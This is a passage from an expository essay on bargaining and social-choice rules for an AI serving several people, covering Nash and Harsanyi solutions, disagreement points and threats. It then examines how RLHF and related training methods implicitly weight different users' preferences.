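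Another reader, Charlie Steiner, doubted that the veil is neutral. He pointed out that people are physical systems, and somebody has to choose how to assign utility functions to them. Different methods give different results, so the modeller could favour themselves without anyone noticing. This problem applies to any rule that combines utilities, including Harsanyi's, but it matters more for an AI that infers its users' preferences than for two people who speak for themselves.

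Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that Garrabrant had shown Nash's outcome to be both utilitarian and egalitarian on suitable scales, but hadn't shown that it was the only such outcome. Garrabrant replied that his original claim might be wrong. He corrected the essay and supplied a counterexample with three people.

Suppose the assistant can always give Ann 10 without reducing what Ben and Cat can get, and Ben's and Cat's possible utilities form a quarter disc of radius 10. Nash's rule with equal exponents gives Ann 10 and the others 7.07 each. Another possible outcome gives Ann 10, Ben 8 and Cat 6. If we multiply these utilities by 0.1, 4 and 3 respectively, they become 1, 32 and 18, which is the largest possible total. Ann's rescaled utility is the smallest of the three and can't be any higher, so the smallest utility is also as large as possible. This outcome therefore passes both tests, and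 so does the one that gives Ben 6 and Cat 8, if we swap their multipliers too.

Ann's multiplier is so small that the egalitarian test doesn't depend on how Ben and Cat are treated. Garrabrant restored uniqueness by requiring everyone to end up with the same rescaled utility, which he thought was arguably the true spirit of egalitarianism. The outcome above then fails, because equalising utilities of 10, 8 and 6 requires giving Cat a larger multiplier than Ben, and with those multipliers the total would be larger if Cat had 8 and Ben had 6.

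### What happens after a coin toss

Garrabrant extended the approach into a general account of decision-making called geometric rationality. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, written about three years later, rebuilds the account in small steps because its author found the original explanation hard to follow. The main technical objection is that Nash's product doesn't treat lotteries the way expected utility theory requires.

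Suppose a coin toss determines what the assistant can do next month. If the coin lands heads, a fault will let the assistant serve only Ann, and the month will be worth (10, 0). If it lands tails, the whole quarter disc will be available. Neither person has a fallback.

Considered alone, the tails month should be worth (7.07, 7.07) under Nash's rule. But before the toss, the assistant can find a plan with a larger product:

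| Policy if the coin lands tails | Ann's expected utility before the toss | Ben's expected utility before the toss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7.07, 7.07) | 8.54 | 3.54 | 30.2 |
| (5, 8.66) | 7.5 | 4.33 | 32.5 |

Ben gets more after tails to make up for the chance that he gets nothing after heads. This is an understandable idea of fairness, but it violates independence. The ranking of the two policies shouldn't depend on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

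Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* accepts the violation and rejects the independence axiom. (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern.) Some readers thought this went too far. One suggested keeping the axiom and letting the pair's joint utility function depend on which event has occurred, so that "tails" becomes part of the outcome. Another didn't want to call the method a form of rationality, because Nash bargaining already had a name and the new one might encourage people to abandon expected utility theory.

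The plan is hard to keep in practice if the coin lands tails. Ann can then point out that the whole quarter disc is available, that neither person has a fallback, and that Nash's rule therefore gives (7.07, 7.07). An assistant that recalculates will accept her argument and break the plan. If Ben foresees this, he has no reason to trust the plan.

The best reply is to bargain once, before the toss, and then follow the weights that bargain implies. The expected gains under the plan are 7.5 and 4.33, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 1.73. With these weights, (5, 8.66) scores 20 and (7.07, 7.07) scores 19.3, before and after the toss. The assistant uses Nash's product only to choose the weights. It then maximises a fixed weighted sum, which satisfies independence.

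This reply answers the objection as it applies to the assistant's later behaviour, but it has limits. When Ann and Ben split a dollar, the implied weights are equal and every split has the same weighted total, so an assistant that remembered only the weights, and not the plan, could give Ann the whole dollar. If the two disagree about the probabilities, fixed weights forgo the gains from the bets that Critch and Russell described. Circumstances may also arise that nobody considered at the start, such as Ben falling ill and needing the assistant far more. Reopening the bargain would then help him, but it would also give Ann a precedent for reopening it whenever the coin lands in her favour.

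### One bargain or many

A shared assistant makes thousands of small decisions, and bargaining over each one separately can waste most of the value it could provide. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about two issues. Winning the first would be worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and winning the second would be worth 1 to Ann and 10 to Ben. Losing an issue is worth 0.

If the assistant applies Nash's rule to the first issue alone and Ann wins with probability p, the product of the expected gains is 10p × (1 − p). This is largest when p is one half, so the assistant tosses a fair coin. It tosses another for the second issue. Each person expects 5 from the issue they care about more and 0.5 from the other, for a total of 5.5.

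In a single bargain over both issues, Ann wins the first and Ben wins the second, and each gets 10. Adding utilities with equal weights gives the same result even if the assistant takes the issues one at a time, because 10 is more than 1 on both issues.

The sum does better because it uses the same exchange rate for both issues. If we rescaled everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 separately for each issue, both issues would tie, and the advantage would disappear. The single Nash bargain implies weights of 1 to 1, and an assistant that applied them to each issue would also give each person 10. Recalculating the weights for each issue therefore causes the waste, whichever rule supplies them.

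Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, found the same difficulty in a different setting. They considered a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, and treated the theories as bargainers, with the person's confidence in each theory as its exponent. In one example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory.

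| Jenny's choices | Value under the utilitarian theory | Value under the common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the choices as separate problems, with the worst result in each as the disagreement point, she follows Nash's rule by tossing a coin for each. The expected value is then 0 under both theories. If she treats them as one problem, she lets the two die and funds the extinction work, which is worth 9 under both.

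Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this dependence on how a decision is described as a serious fault. The most complete description would include every other decision the person will ever make, which is impractical, and any smaller description is arbitrary. They tentatively prefer a version of the rival approach, which weights each moral theory's values by the person's confidence in that theory and adds them up. They don't count the Nash approach's violation of independence as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to expected utility theory must violate at least one of its axioms.

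When we add up values, a small probability of an enormous value can dominate the decision. For example, somebody may be almost certain that insects feel nothing, but because there are about 10¹⁹ insects, even a tiny chance that they suffer may determine how this person spends their life. Nash's rule is less easily dominated in this way, although it can still happen with some disagreement points. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether this counts for or against the rule, because it may be right to act on a tiny chance when the stakes are large enough. For an AI with many principals, Nash's rule would at least limit the influence of someone who has little claim to it but reports enormous numbers.

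A practical compromise is for Ann and Ben to bargain over a broad sample of the tasks they expect, and apply the resulting weights to each task as it comes up. Someone has to choose the sample, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's worry about arbitrary descriptions still applies. But in the example, the sample needs only one issue of each kind to raise both people's utility from 5.5 to 10.

Payments can also connect separate decisions. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob must divide a pile of tokens. In the discussion that followed, the pile has 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. If they bargain over the tokens alone, each gets 50, so Alice receives 50 cents and Bob $500 million. If Bob can pay Alice, he takes all the tokens and gives her half of the $1 billion. One reader thought Alice shouldn't expect more than a dollar,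 because that is all the whole pile is worth to her. The author replied that the two are equally necessary to the deal, since either can prevent it.

Principals who don't want to pay each other could trade weights instead, an idea the essay takes from Critch. Ann might accept a smaller weight in later decisions in return for getting her way today. The assistant would have to record these trades, but neither person would need to list every future decision in advance.

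### Choosing a fallback when nobody is negotiating

Setting the weights by Nash's rule still requires a disagreement point. This is often easy to identify when two companies negotiate over a shared machine. But when an AI combines the preferences of a million users who never meet, the users don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if negotiations failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had the same problem with moral theories, and they treated the disagreement point as something to choose with the aim of getting acceptable results.

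The status quo is an obvious candidate. It ensures that nobody ends up worse off than they are now, which makes people more likely to accept the AI. But it also protects whatever advantages they already have. If Ann's factory is already polluting Ben's river when the AI starts, Ben has to offer her something to stop, whereas if the river is still clean, Ann has to compensate him before she can pollute it. People would also have an incentive to grab what they can before then.

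Requiring that everyone gain can also stop the system from acting. In the discussion of the 2020 essay, a reader imagined a "consensus spoiler", who always wants the opposite of what others want. If one of a million users has preferences exactly opposite to Ben's, anything that helps Ben hurts that user. No change can then benefit everybody, so Nash's rule has no gains to multiply.

A second candidate for the disagreement point is what each person can secure alone, whatever the others do. In one example, Ann and Ben each walk past a dollar. Ann reaches the first dollar before Ben does, but if she leaves it, he can take both. If the disagreement point is zero for both, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives Ben $1.33 and Ann $0.67, because he could have had two dollars and she could have had only one. A reader replied that each of them can pick up a dollar alone. If the disagreement point is therefore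 one dollar each, there is nothing left to bargain over, and each keeps one dollar.

This choice still lets Ben's power over Ann affect the result, because what she can secure depends on what he could do to her. Her cheaper assistant is worth 3.5 but needs accounts that Ben can lock. If we ignore that possibility, the disagreement point is (3.5, 0) and the solution is (8, 6). If Ben commits himself to locking the accounts, which would leave him 2 worse off, he gets 6.6. But Ann can secure only 0, and Ben can also secure 0 by leaving the accounts alone. With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the solution is (7.07, 7.07). Ben gets more than he would by making the threat, because the calculation includes the harm he could do to Ann but leaves out the loss to himself.

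Among strangers who use the same AI, it isn't even clear what actions to consider. The reader who had discussed the two dollars therefore suggested a third candidate for the disagreement point, in which the AI would do whatever a randomly chosen participant likes best if there were no agreement. The designer can calculate this from the utility functions alone. For Ann and Ben, it means an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10), so the disagreement point is (5, 5) and the solution is (7.07, 7.07), which both prefer to the lottery.

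Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also considered using each party's worst available outcome as the disagreement point. On the quarter disc this is harmless, since the worst for each person is 0. But suppose the provider adds a policy worth (−50, 0), which nobody would choose. The disagreement point becomes (−50, 0), and the solution moves to about (1.9, 9.8). Ann loses most of her 7.07 because of an option that would never be used. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest counting only Pareto optimal outcomes, which excludes the added policy and restores the solution to (7.07, 7.07).

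### How spite pays

The random principal seems the fairest of these candidates, except when someone's favourite outcome includes harm to someone else. Suppose the assistant could also torment Ben, which would leave him at −100 and give Ann slightly more than 10. That policy is now Ann's favourite. An even chance of (10, −100) or (0, 10) puts the disagreement point at (5, −45), and the Nash solution is then about (9.94, 1.07).

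The assistant never torments Ben, but he accepts a deal that gives him almost nothing because the alternative is a coin toss that might leave him at −100. The table shows how the solution changes depending on how much Ann's favourite outcome would harm him.

| Ben's utility under Ann's favourite outcome | Disagreement point | Nash's outcome | Implied weights, Ann to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 5) | (7.07, 7.07) | 1 to 1 |
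| −10 | (5, 0) | (8.4, 5.4) | 1.6 to 1 |
| −20 | (5, −5) | (9.1, 4.1) | 2.2 to 1 |
| −100 | (5, −45) | (9.94, 1.07) | 9.3 to 1 |

Even a slight preference for hurting Ben makes the harmful policy Ann's favourite, and the rule then counts the full harm to him. Under the equal-weight sum, a preference that slight would make almost no difference, and the solution would stay at (7.07, 7.07).

Stronger spite does affect the sum. If Ann's utility is what she gets for herself minus half of what Ben gets, adding her utility to Ben's gives a + b/2, and the assistant chooses (8.94, 4.47). If she is generous and adds half of what Ben gets, the total is a + 1.5b, and she gets only about 5.5. The 2020 essay expresses concern about this effect, which penalises generous people for caring about others. A designer can avoid both problems by leaving out people's preferences about each other, but this also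 discards a parent's concern for a child.

Thomas Cederborg has raised an objection of this kind to a version of CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on humanity's considered wishes. In that version, delegates negotiate on everyone's behalf, and if they can't agree, the AI does what one randomly chosen person wants. Cederborg argued that this gives extra bargaining power to people who want to hurt others. Even in a large population, if one person in a hundred would leave everybody else at −10,000, the lottery lowers everyone else's fallback by about 100.

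The rule also rewards people for pretending to be spiteful or becoming so. If Ben answers Ann by adopting an equally cruel favourite, the disagreement point becomes (−45, −45) and the solution returns to (7.07, 7.07). Neither has gained anything, but if bargaining failed, each would now expect −45 instead of the original 5. Rawls's complaint that threat advantage is no basis for justice applies here even though nobody has made a threat.

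One repair is to let the randomly chosen person pick only policies that leave everyone else at least as well off as they would be without the AI. Ann's favourite would then be worth (10, 0) again, and the disagreement point would return to (5, 5). This restriction resembles Gauthier's ban on improving your bargaining position by harming others. It again requires an estimate of what people would have without the AI, but only as a lower limit, so a small error would matter less than if the estimate were the whole disagreement point.

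### Attempts to make threats matter less

The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor looked for a more general solution in a series of posts in 2022. The series began with the cooperation-competition (CoCo) value, a method for two people who can pay each other. Each person's payoff is the average of both payoffs plus half the difference between their own payoff and the other person's. The two cooperate to maximize the average, then use the differences to work out who pays whom.

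Suppose Alice and Bob sell hot dogs. Alice can make 200 dollars at the beach or 100 at the airport. Bob can make half as much as Alice at either place, and going to the same place halves their earnings. They earn the most if Alice goes to the beach and Bob goes to the airport, which makes 250 dollars in total, or 125 each if split equally. If they were competing to out-earn each other, both would go to the beach, where Alice would make 50 dollars more than Bob. Half of that difference, 25 dollars, is added to Alice's equal share and subtracted from Bob's, so Alice should end up with 150 dollars and Bob with 100. Since she makes 200 at the beach, she pays him 50.

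The CoCo value can be generalised to cases where people can't pay each other, and this generalisation includes Nash's solution as a special case. Diffractor found that Harsanyi had reached the same generalisation in 1963 by extending Nash's theory. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor warned that the CoCo value gives everyone a reason to invent worse ways to hurt other people. If you can do something that doesn't matter to you but that somebody else would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid, the CoCo value gives you 500 dollars for not doing it.

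Diffractor blamed the assumption that having more options never makes you worse off. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If your car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve, and you do well. Adding a steering wheel lets you swerve, so the opponent can now insist that you do. Similarly, it may be worth paying somebody to prevent harm that they can't otherwise avoid causing, but that doesn't mean we should pay somebody who could easily choose not to cause it.

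Diffractor proposed that each person's fallback should be the best response to the other's fallback. Ben's threat to lock the accounts fails this test because carrying it out would only hurt him. The disagreement point therefore stays at (3.5, 0), and the solution is (8, 6). Diffractor also allowed fallbacks that depend on a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, as long as nobody gains by ignoring the signal.

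This excludes bluffs but not spite. If Ben enjoyed locking the accounts, doing so would be his best response, and his threat would count in full. A commenter pointed out that the method also gives people an incentive to change their preferences before the bargaining starts. Diffractor acknowledged that many pairs of fallbacks usually pass the test, with no obvious way to choose between them. Diffractor also acknowledged that, with more than two people, the value of a coalition depends on whether everyone outside it cooperates, forms rival groups or fights.

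Other readers questioned the aim. One thought that threats look ugly mainly because people already have empathy and moral agreements, and that once the utilities include these, the threat-based solution may correctly describe ideal bargaining. That could be true as a prediction, but it gives a designer no reason to let the AI reward a user who has neither empathy nor moral agreements.

Diffractor's next proposal, the ROSE value, gives the same payoffs even if we add buttons that let people destroy each other's utility, however powerful the buttons are. It is still vulnerable to threats that someone carries out only if the other side behaves in a certain way, and Diffractor kept looking for a version that would resist these too.

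A reader's example shows that resistance to threats can go too far. Bob has baked some bread, which he can either sell to Alice or throw away. By the reader's calculation, Alice gets the bread for one cent under the ROSE value. Refusing to sell looks like a threat to destroy something she wants, so Bob's ability to refuse barely raises the price, and he can't recover the cost of the flour. To avoid this, he would have to agree on a price with Alice before baking, when refusing would still save him money and not just deprive her of bread.

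## 2020 to 2026: Weights implied by training on many people's judgements

While the essays on the Nash product discussed which rule a future AI should follow, companies building chatbots were already combining many people's preferences, often without choosing a rule. They asked people to compare answers, pooled the comparisons and trained a model on them. Pooling still gives each person some weight, and these weights generally match neither Nash's nor Harsanyi's.

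### From comparisons to scores

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such judgements to build a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then train the language model to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

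The reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which allows for mistakes. If one answer scores d points more than another, people should prefer it with probability

1/(1 + e^−d).

The predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is 50 per cent when the two scores are equal, 73 per cent when they differ by 1, and 98 per cent when they differ by 4. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded judgements most likely.

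This would be reasonable if one person had made all the judgements. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the judges have different tastes and the training data don't record who judged what, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers. The result assumes that developers choose pairs at random and collect plenty of judgements.

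This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins under the formula equals its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer that won more often must have the higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also rewrite an answer's Borda count as an average over people. Each person contributes the percentage of all answers that they like less than that one. Pooling therefore adds up everybody's preferences equally, but on a scale of percentiles. This is another normalisation, like the 0-to-1 scale, and it does not reflect whether somebody's favourite answer is slightly or vastly better than their second choice.

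"Everybody" here means the people who supplied the judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if they are contractors who don't resemble the wider population, the model implicitly combines the contractors' preferences, not society's. Someone who submits twice as many comparisons as another person also gets twice the weight.

### A majority of 60 per cent

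Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Feedback from these customers trains the chatbot to leave the grant out. That saves most students a little time, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

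Suppose that answer X leaves out the grant and answer Y explains it. For 60 per cent of users, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0. For the other 40 per cent, X is worth 0 and Y is worth 4. These values are on a common scale, and the chatbot can also choose between the two answers at random. If nobody makes mistakes, X wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so pooled training chooses X. The table compares pooled training with three other rules.

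| Rule | How often the chatbot gives X | Value to each of the 60% | Value to each of the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons without mistakes | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Maximise the worse-off group's utility | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Nash product, headcounts as exponents | 60% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0% | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

Choosing X maximises a weighted sum only if a unit of utility for someone in the majority counts at least 8/3 times as much as a unit for someone in the minority. Nobody at the company chose that ratio, which follows from giving each judgement one vote when the minority has four times as much at stake.

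People do make mistakes, though, and this changes the result. Suppose each person's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the utilities above as that person's scores. Members of the majority then pick X only 73 per cent of the time, because they don't much mind either way. Members of the minority pick Y 98 per cent of the time. X wins

0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.02,

or about 45 per cent of comparisons, so pooled training chooses Y, as the equal-weight sum does. The strength of people's preferences has entered the data through their labelling errors.

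This is a fragile way to learn what people care about. If everyone judged more carefully, so that the majority made a mistake one time in seven instead of about one in four, X would win again. The method also treats consistency as a measure of how much is at stake, so a poor student who rushes through the questions will appear to care little about the grant, and a meticulous person who never makes a mistake will appear to care a lot.

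The result also depends on which answers people compare. Suppose again that judges make no mistakes, but add a third answer, Z, a clumsy version of Y that everybody ranks just below Y. X wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival. Y wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with X and all of its comparisons with Z, for an average of 70 per cent. Adding Z, which nobody ranks first, therefore makes pooled training favour Y instead of X.

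Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling ranks answers by average utility if people's disagreements have the same spread for every answer. But they also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from error-free comparisons alone. For example, changing the minority's 4 to 0.4 would make the equal-weight sum favour X without changing any recorded judgement.

### How much average utility can be lost

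Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose. They divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility the method achieves, and call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. In the example without mistakes, the ratio is 1.6 to 0.6, or about 2.7.

Their model puts all utilities between 0 and 1 and assumes that everybody makes mistakes at the same rate for a given difference in utility. A number β describes how reliable people are. When β is 5, for instance, people pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3 per cent of the time. If each person supplies only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

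(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

This is about 2.5 when β is 5, and close to β/2 for larger values.

The proof uses a population that produces no useful data. With β at 5, suppose that 2.5 per cent of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining users value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The minority nearly always pick A, while the majority only slightly prefer the other answers, and at these group sizes the two effects cancel. Every answer then wins half of its comparisons against every other. A has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other answer, but the developers can't tell this from the comparisons. With many possible answers, they have almost no chance of guessing which one is A.

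Pooled training can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. Without a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, its distortion is at least about β for large β, and at most the square of the minimum, or about 6.4 when β is 5. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, fits its scores with the same formula, so the top-ranked chatbot may not be the one that serves its users best on average.

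Real training limits how far the model may move, and under that limit the distortion can grow exponentially with β. For example, suppose β is 10. One user in 2,000 values answer B at 1 and answers A and C at 0, while everybody else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Suppose also that A and B are each compared with C ten thousand times as often as with each other. Both nearly always lose to C, but B beats it 0.055 per cent of the time, because a few users strongly prefer B, and A beats it only 0.037 per cent of the time, so the reward model scores B above A.

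That does no harm as long as the chatbot can give answer C. But if the original model hardly ever produced C, and the limit keeps C rare, training can only shift the chatbot between A and B. It shifts towards B, although A's average utility is 200 times as high. The example is extreme. Developers could rule out this mismatch by drawing the answers for comparison from the original model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens in that case.

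### Two things called Nash

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion in every setting that Gölz and colleagues study, with or without the limit. The "Nash" in its name refers to Nash equilibrium, a situation in a game where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and not to Nash's bargaining solution.

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes the training target as an equilibrium of a game between two imaginary players. Each player picks a policy for the chatbot, a random user compares an answer from each policy, and each player tries to win as often as possible. No rival policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time, including the policy with the highest average utility. This limits how far the method can fall behind that policy.

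The players in this game are not the users, and there are no gains over a disagreement point. In the 60/40 example without mistakes, X wins most comparisons, so the equilibrium policy always gives X, whereas maximizing the Nash product gives X 60 per cent of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) calls the equilibrium policy a "Nash solution", which readers could also confuse with the Nash bargaining solution.

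Some training methods use Nash bargaining. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes an algorithm that recalculates Nash weights at every training step, but for training objectives rather than people. It chooses the weights so that each is about 1 divided by the resulting gain, as in the standard Nash rule.

Training can produce a Nash bargain that nobody planned. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies models that repeatedly learn from their own outputs after people with different preferences have selected the ones they like. When two groups prefer sufficiently different outputs, the resulting mix maximises a Nash product whose exponents are the groups' shares of the preferences. In simulations that varied one group's share from 10 to 90 per cent, the outputs matched that share when the groups' preferences were furthest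 apart, and matched it less well when they were closer. At the greatest separation, a 60/40 population would therefore get a 60/40 mix of outputs, however much each group cared.

### Training with a rule chosen in advance

*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) keeps each party's comparisons separate. One of its examples has two groups of equal size and three possible answers, A, B and C. The first group values A at 1 and B at 0, and the second group values them the other way round. Both value C, a compromise, at slightly less than 1. Each answer wins half of its error-free comparisons, so a pooled reward model scores all three equally. A chatbot that picks one at random then gives people an average value of less than 2/3. If it knew each group's utilities, it could always give C, which is worth nearly 1 to everyone.

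Their method estimates a separate reward function for each party. It assumes that these functions combine a few shared features in different proportions, so data from one party help to estimate the others' functions. The method then scores each policy using the least favourable estimates that fit the data, and picks the policy with the best score. Developers can define the best score as the highest product of the parties' gains (Nash), the highest average utility (utilitarian), or the highest utility for the worst-off party. The leximin rule also starts by maximising the worst-off party's utility, then breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off. The same error bound applies to all three definitions, so a shortage of data is no reason to prefer one of them.

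A revised version of the paper tests the Nash version in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters. Half the parties supply twice as many comparisons as the rest. The researchers ran the test 100 times at each sample size, from at least 150 comparisons per party to at least 3,000. Their method came closer to the best Nash product than pooling did at every size. Giving each party equal total weight in the pool didn't close the gap, because a single reward model still couldn't represent three clusters with different tastes. The parties are artificial and have nine possible actions, so the simulation shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that real users' preferences share so few features.

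Nash's rule again requires a zero point for each person's utility, which comparisons between answers, like choices among gambles, don't determine. The first version of the paper sets each party's zero at its worst possible answer, and mentions the original model's answers as an alternative. The revised version adds a fixed constant to everyone's utilities to keep them positive, and warns that different constants may lead to different policies.

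Adding a constant c to every utility does not affect how well the model fits the data, but it can change the answer Nash's rule gives. In the 60/40 example, the Nash product with headcount exponents gives X with probability 0.6 − c/4. A constant of 1 therefore reduces X from 60 per cent of answers to 35 per cent. At 2.4 or more, the chatbot always gives Y, as Harsanyi's equal-weight sum requires.

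The two versions of the paper also differ in whether they treat each request as a separate bargain. The first does, multiplying the parties' gains for each request and then averaging the products. The second treats all the requests as one bargain, averaging each party's utility over them and then multiplying. Only the second lets a party give way on requests it cares little about in return for more on the others, as Ann and Ben did when they bargained over two issues together.

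### Protecting the smaller group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) chose the rule that helps the worst-off group. Their algorithm groups users with similar tastes and fits a reward model for each group. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the chatbot in that group's favour.

They first ran a small experiment with film reviews, in which 80 per cent of the simulated users wanted positive sentiment and 20 per cent wanted short answers. Ordinary training, which pools everyone's judgements, produced positive text that was too long for the minority, whereas the new method produced text that was both positive and short. They then used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and varied the groups' relative sizes. When the groups were equal, a single reward model correctly predicted 67 per cent of one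 group's judgements and 70 per cent of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, the model correctly predicted 72 per cent of the larger group's judgements and 42 per cent of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

The table shows how often GPT-4, judging on behalf of each group, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Win rate for the larger group | Win rate for the smaller group |
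|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, 2 to 1 | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, 6 to 1 | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The smaller group gained a lot and the larger group lost almost nothing. But the test involved no real people and used only 50 requests, so a difference of two points is about one answer. The result also suggests that these two groups could both get much of what they wanted from the same answers. In the 60/40 example, the two groups can't, and the rule that protects the worse-off group achieves only half the average utility of the equal-weight sum.

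To apply that rule, a developer also has to know which group is worse off, and comparisons can't show this. Suppose the majority's reward model added 1 to all its scores. It would predict the same judgements as before, but the majority would look better off, and the chatbot would give X 60 per cent of the time instead of 80. If the minority's scores were raised by 1 instead, the chatbot would always give X. A developer who uses this method therefore has to decide what level of well-being for one group equals a given level for the other, as Harsanyi's judge had to do for Ann and Ben.

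*MPO* (2025) relates the method to training on a weighted sum. Maximising the smallest reward is the same as maximising a weighted sum whose weights are picked by an opponent to make the sum as small as possible. So the method has weights too, but they depend on which group is currently behind. According to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), the method performs much worse when one group supplies much less data than another. The minority it should protect is often the group with less data. The paper's remedy is to use all the data together to learn the traits that groups share. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies welfare functions earlier, to decide whose feedback to spend money on collecting.

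Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed a reward model for developers who don't know which groups exist. It gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score, and a wide range is a sign that people disagree. A cautious developer can then train on the low end of the range, which protects the people who dislike the answer most.

They tested this on a public set of judgements in which some raters had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones. A standard reward model trained on both scored the harmful answer higher on 25 per cent of the requests designed to trick a chatbot. The cautious version did so on 13 per cent. On ordinary requests, the cautious version matched the raters' choice of the more helpful answer 66 per cent of the time, and the standard model 68 per cent. Like maximin, this kind of caution can let a few people with extreme objections veto an answer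 that everyone else needs.

### Who gains by lying

People who know how a model combines their judgements may report them dishonestly, and which lie works depends on the rule. The next table shows what the 60 per cent majority in the example could do if the minority stays honest.

| Rule | X when everyone is honest | False report by the majority | X afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons with labelling errors | 0% | Just over a third of them always pick X | 100% |
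| Equal-weight sum of reported utilities | 0% | X is worth 3, not 1 | 100% |
| Maximise the worse-off group's utility | 80% | X is worth 0.5, not 1 | 89% |
| Nash product, headcounts as exponents | 60% | X is worth any other positive amount | 60% |

People gain by exaggerating their benefits under the sum, as Ann did, and by understating them under the rule for the worse-off. The minority can understate too. If its members claim that Y is worth only 1 to them, they receive it half the time instead of a fifth of the time.

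Nash's rule resists both lies here only because there is no compromise to lie about. In the example with answers A, B and C, suppose the compromise, C, is worth 0.9 to each of two equal groups. Nash's rule then always picks C if both groups are truthful. If the first group claims that C is worth only 0.4 to its members, the chatbot gives A instead of C a sixth of the time. This raises the first group's true utility from 0.9 to about 0.92 and lowers the second group's from 0.9 to 0.75. Any rule that gives larger groups more weight, including Nash's, also rewards people for opening extra accounts.

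When pooled comparisons contain no labelling errors, people can manipulate the result in a different way. In the example with X, Y and the clumsy answer Z, honest judgements led to Y. If a little over a third of the majority pretend to prefer Z to Y, Y's average falls below 60 per cent and X wins. Voters can do the same under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the people who train chatbots have the same incentive.

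*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest person out of k can cause existing methods to produce a badly misaligned policy. It also proves that any strategyproof method, under which nobody can gain by lying, must perform k times worse than the best policy in some cases.

Random dictatorship shows how such a loss can arise. The chatbot picks one user at random and gives that user's favourite answer, so nobody has a reason to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this as its main example of a strategyproof rule. In the 60/40 case, random dictatorship gives X 60 per cent of the time, the same as Nash's product with headcount exponents. But suppose ten people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and 0 to the others, and a compromise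 is worth 0.9 to everyone. The compromise would produce a total of 9, while random dictatorship produces a total of 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm based on a median, which is hard to exploit because someone already above it can't raise it by exaggerating. If the data cover the relevant answers well enough, the algorithm is approximately strategyproof, and it approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and judgements grow. This makes it more promising for a chatbot with millions of users than for Ann and Ben, since two people have no useful median.

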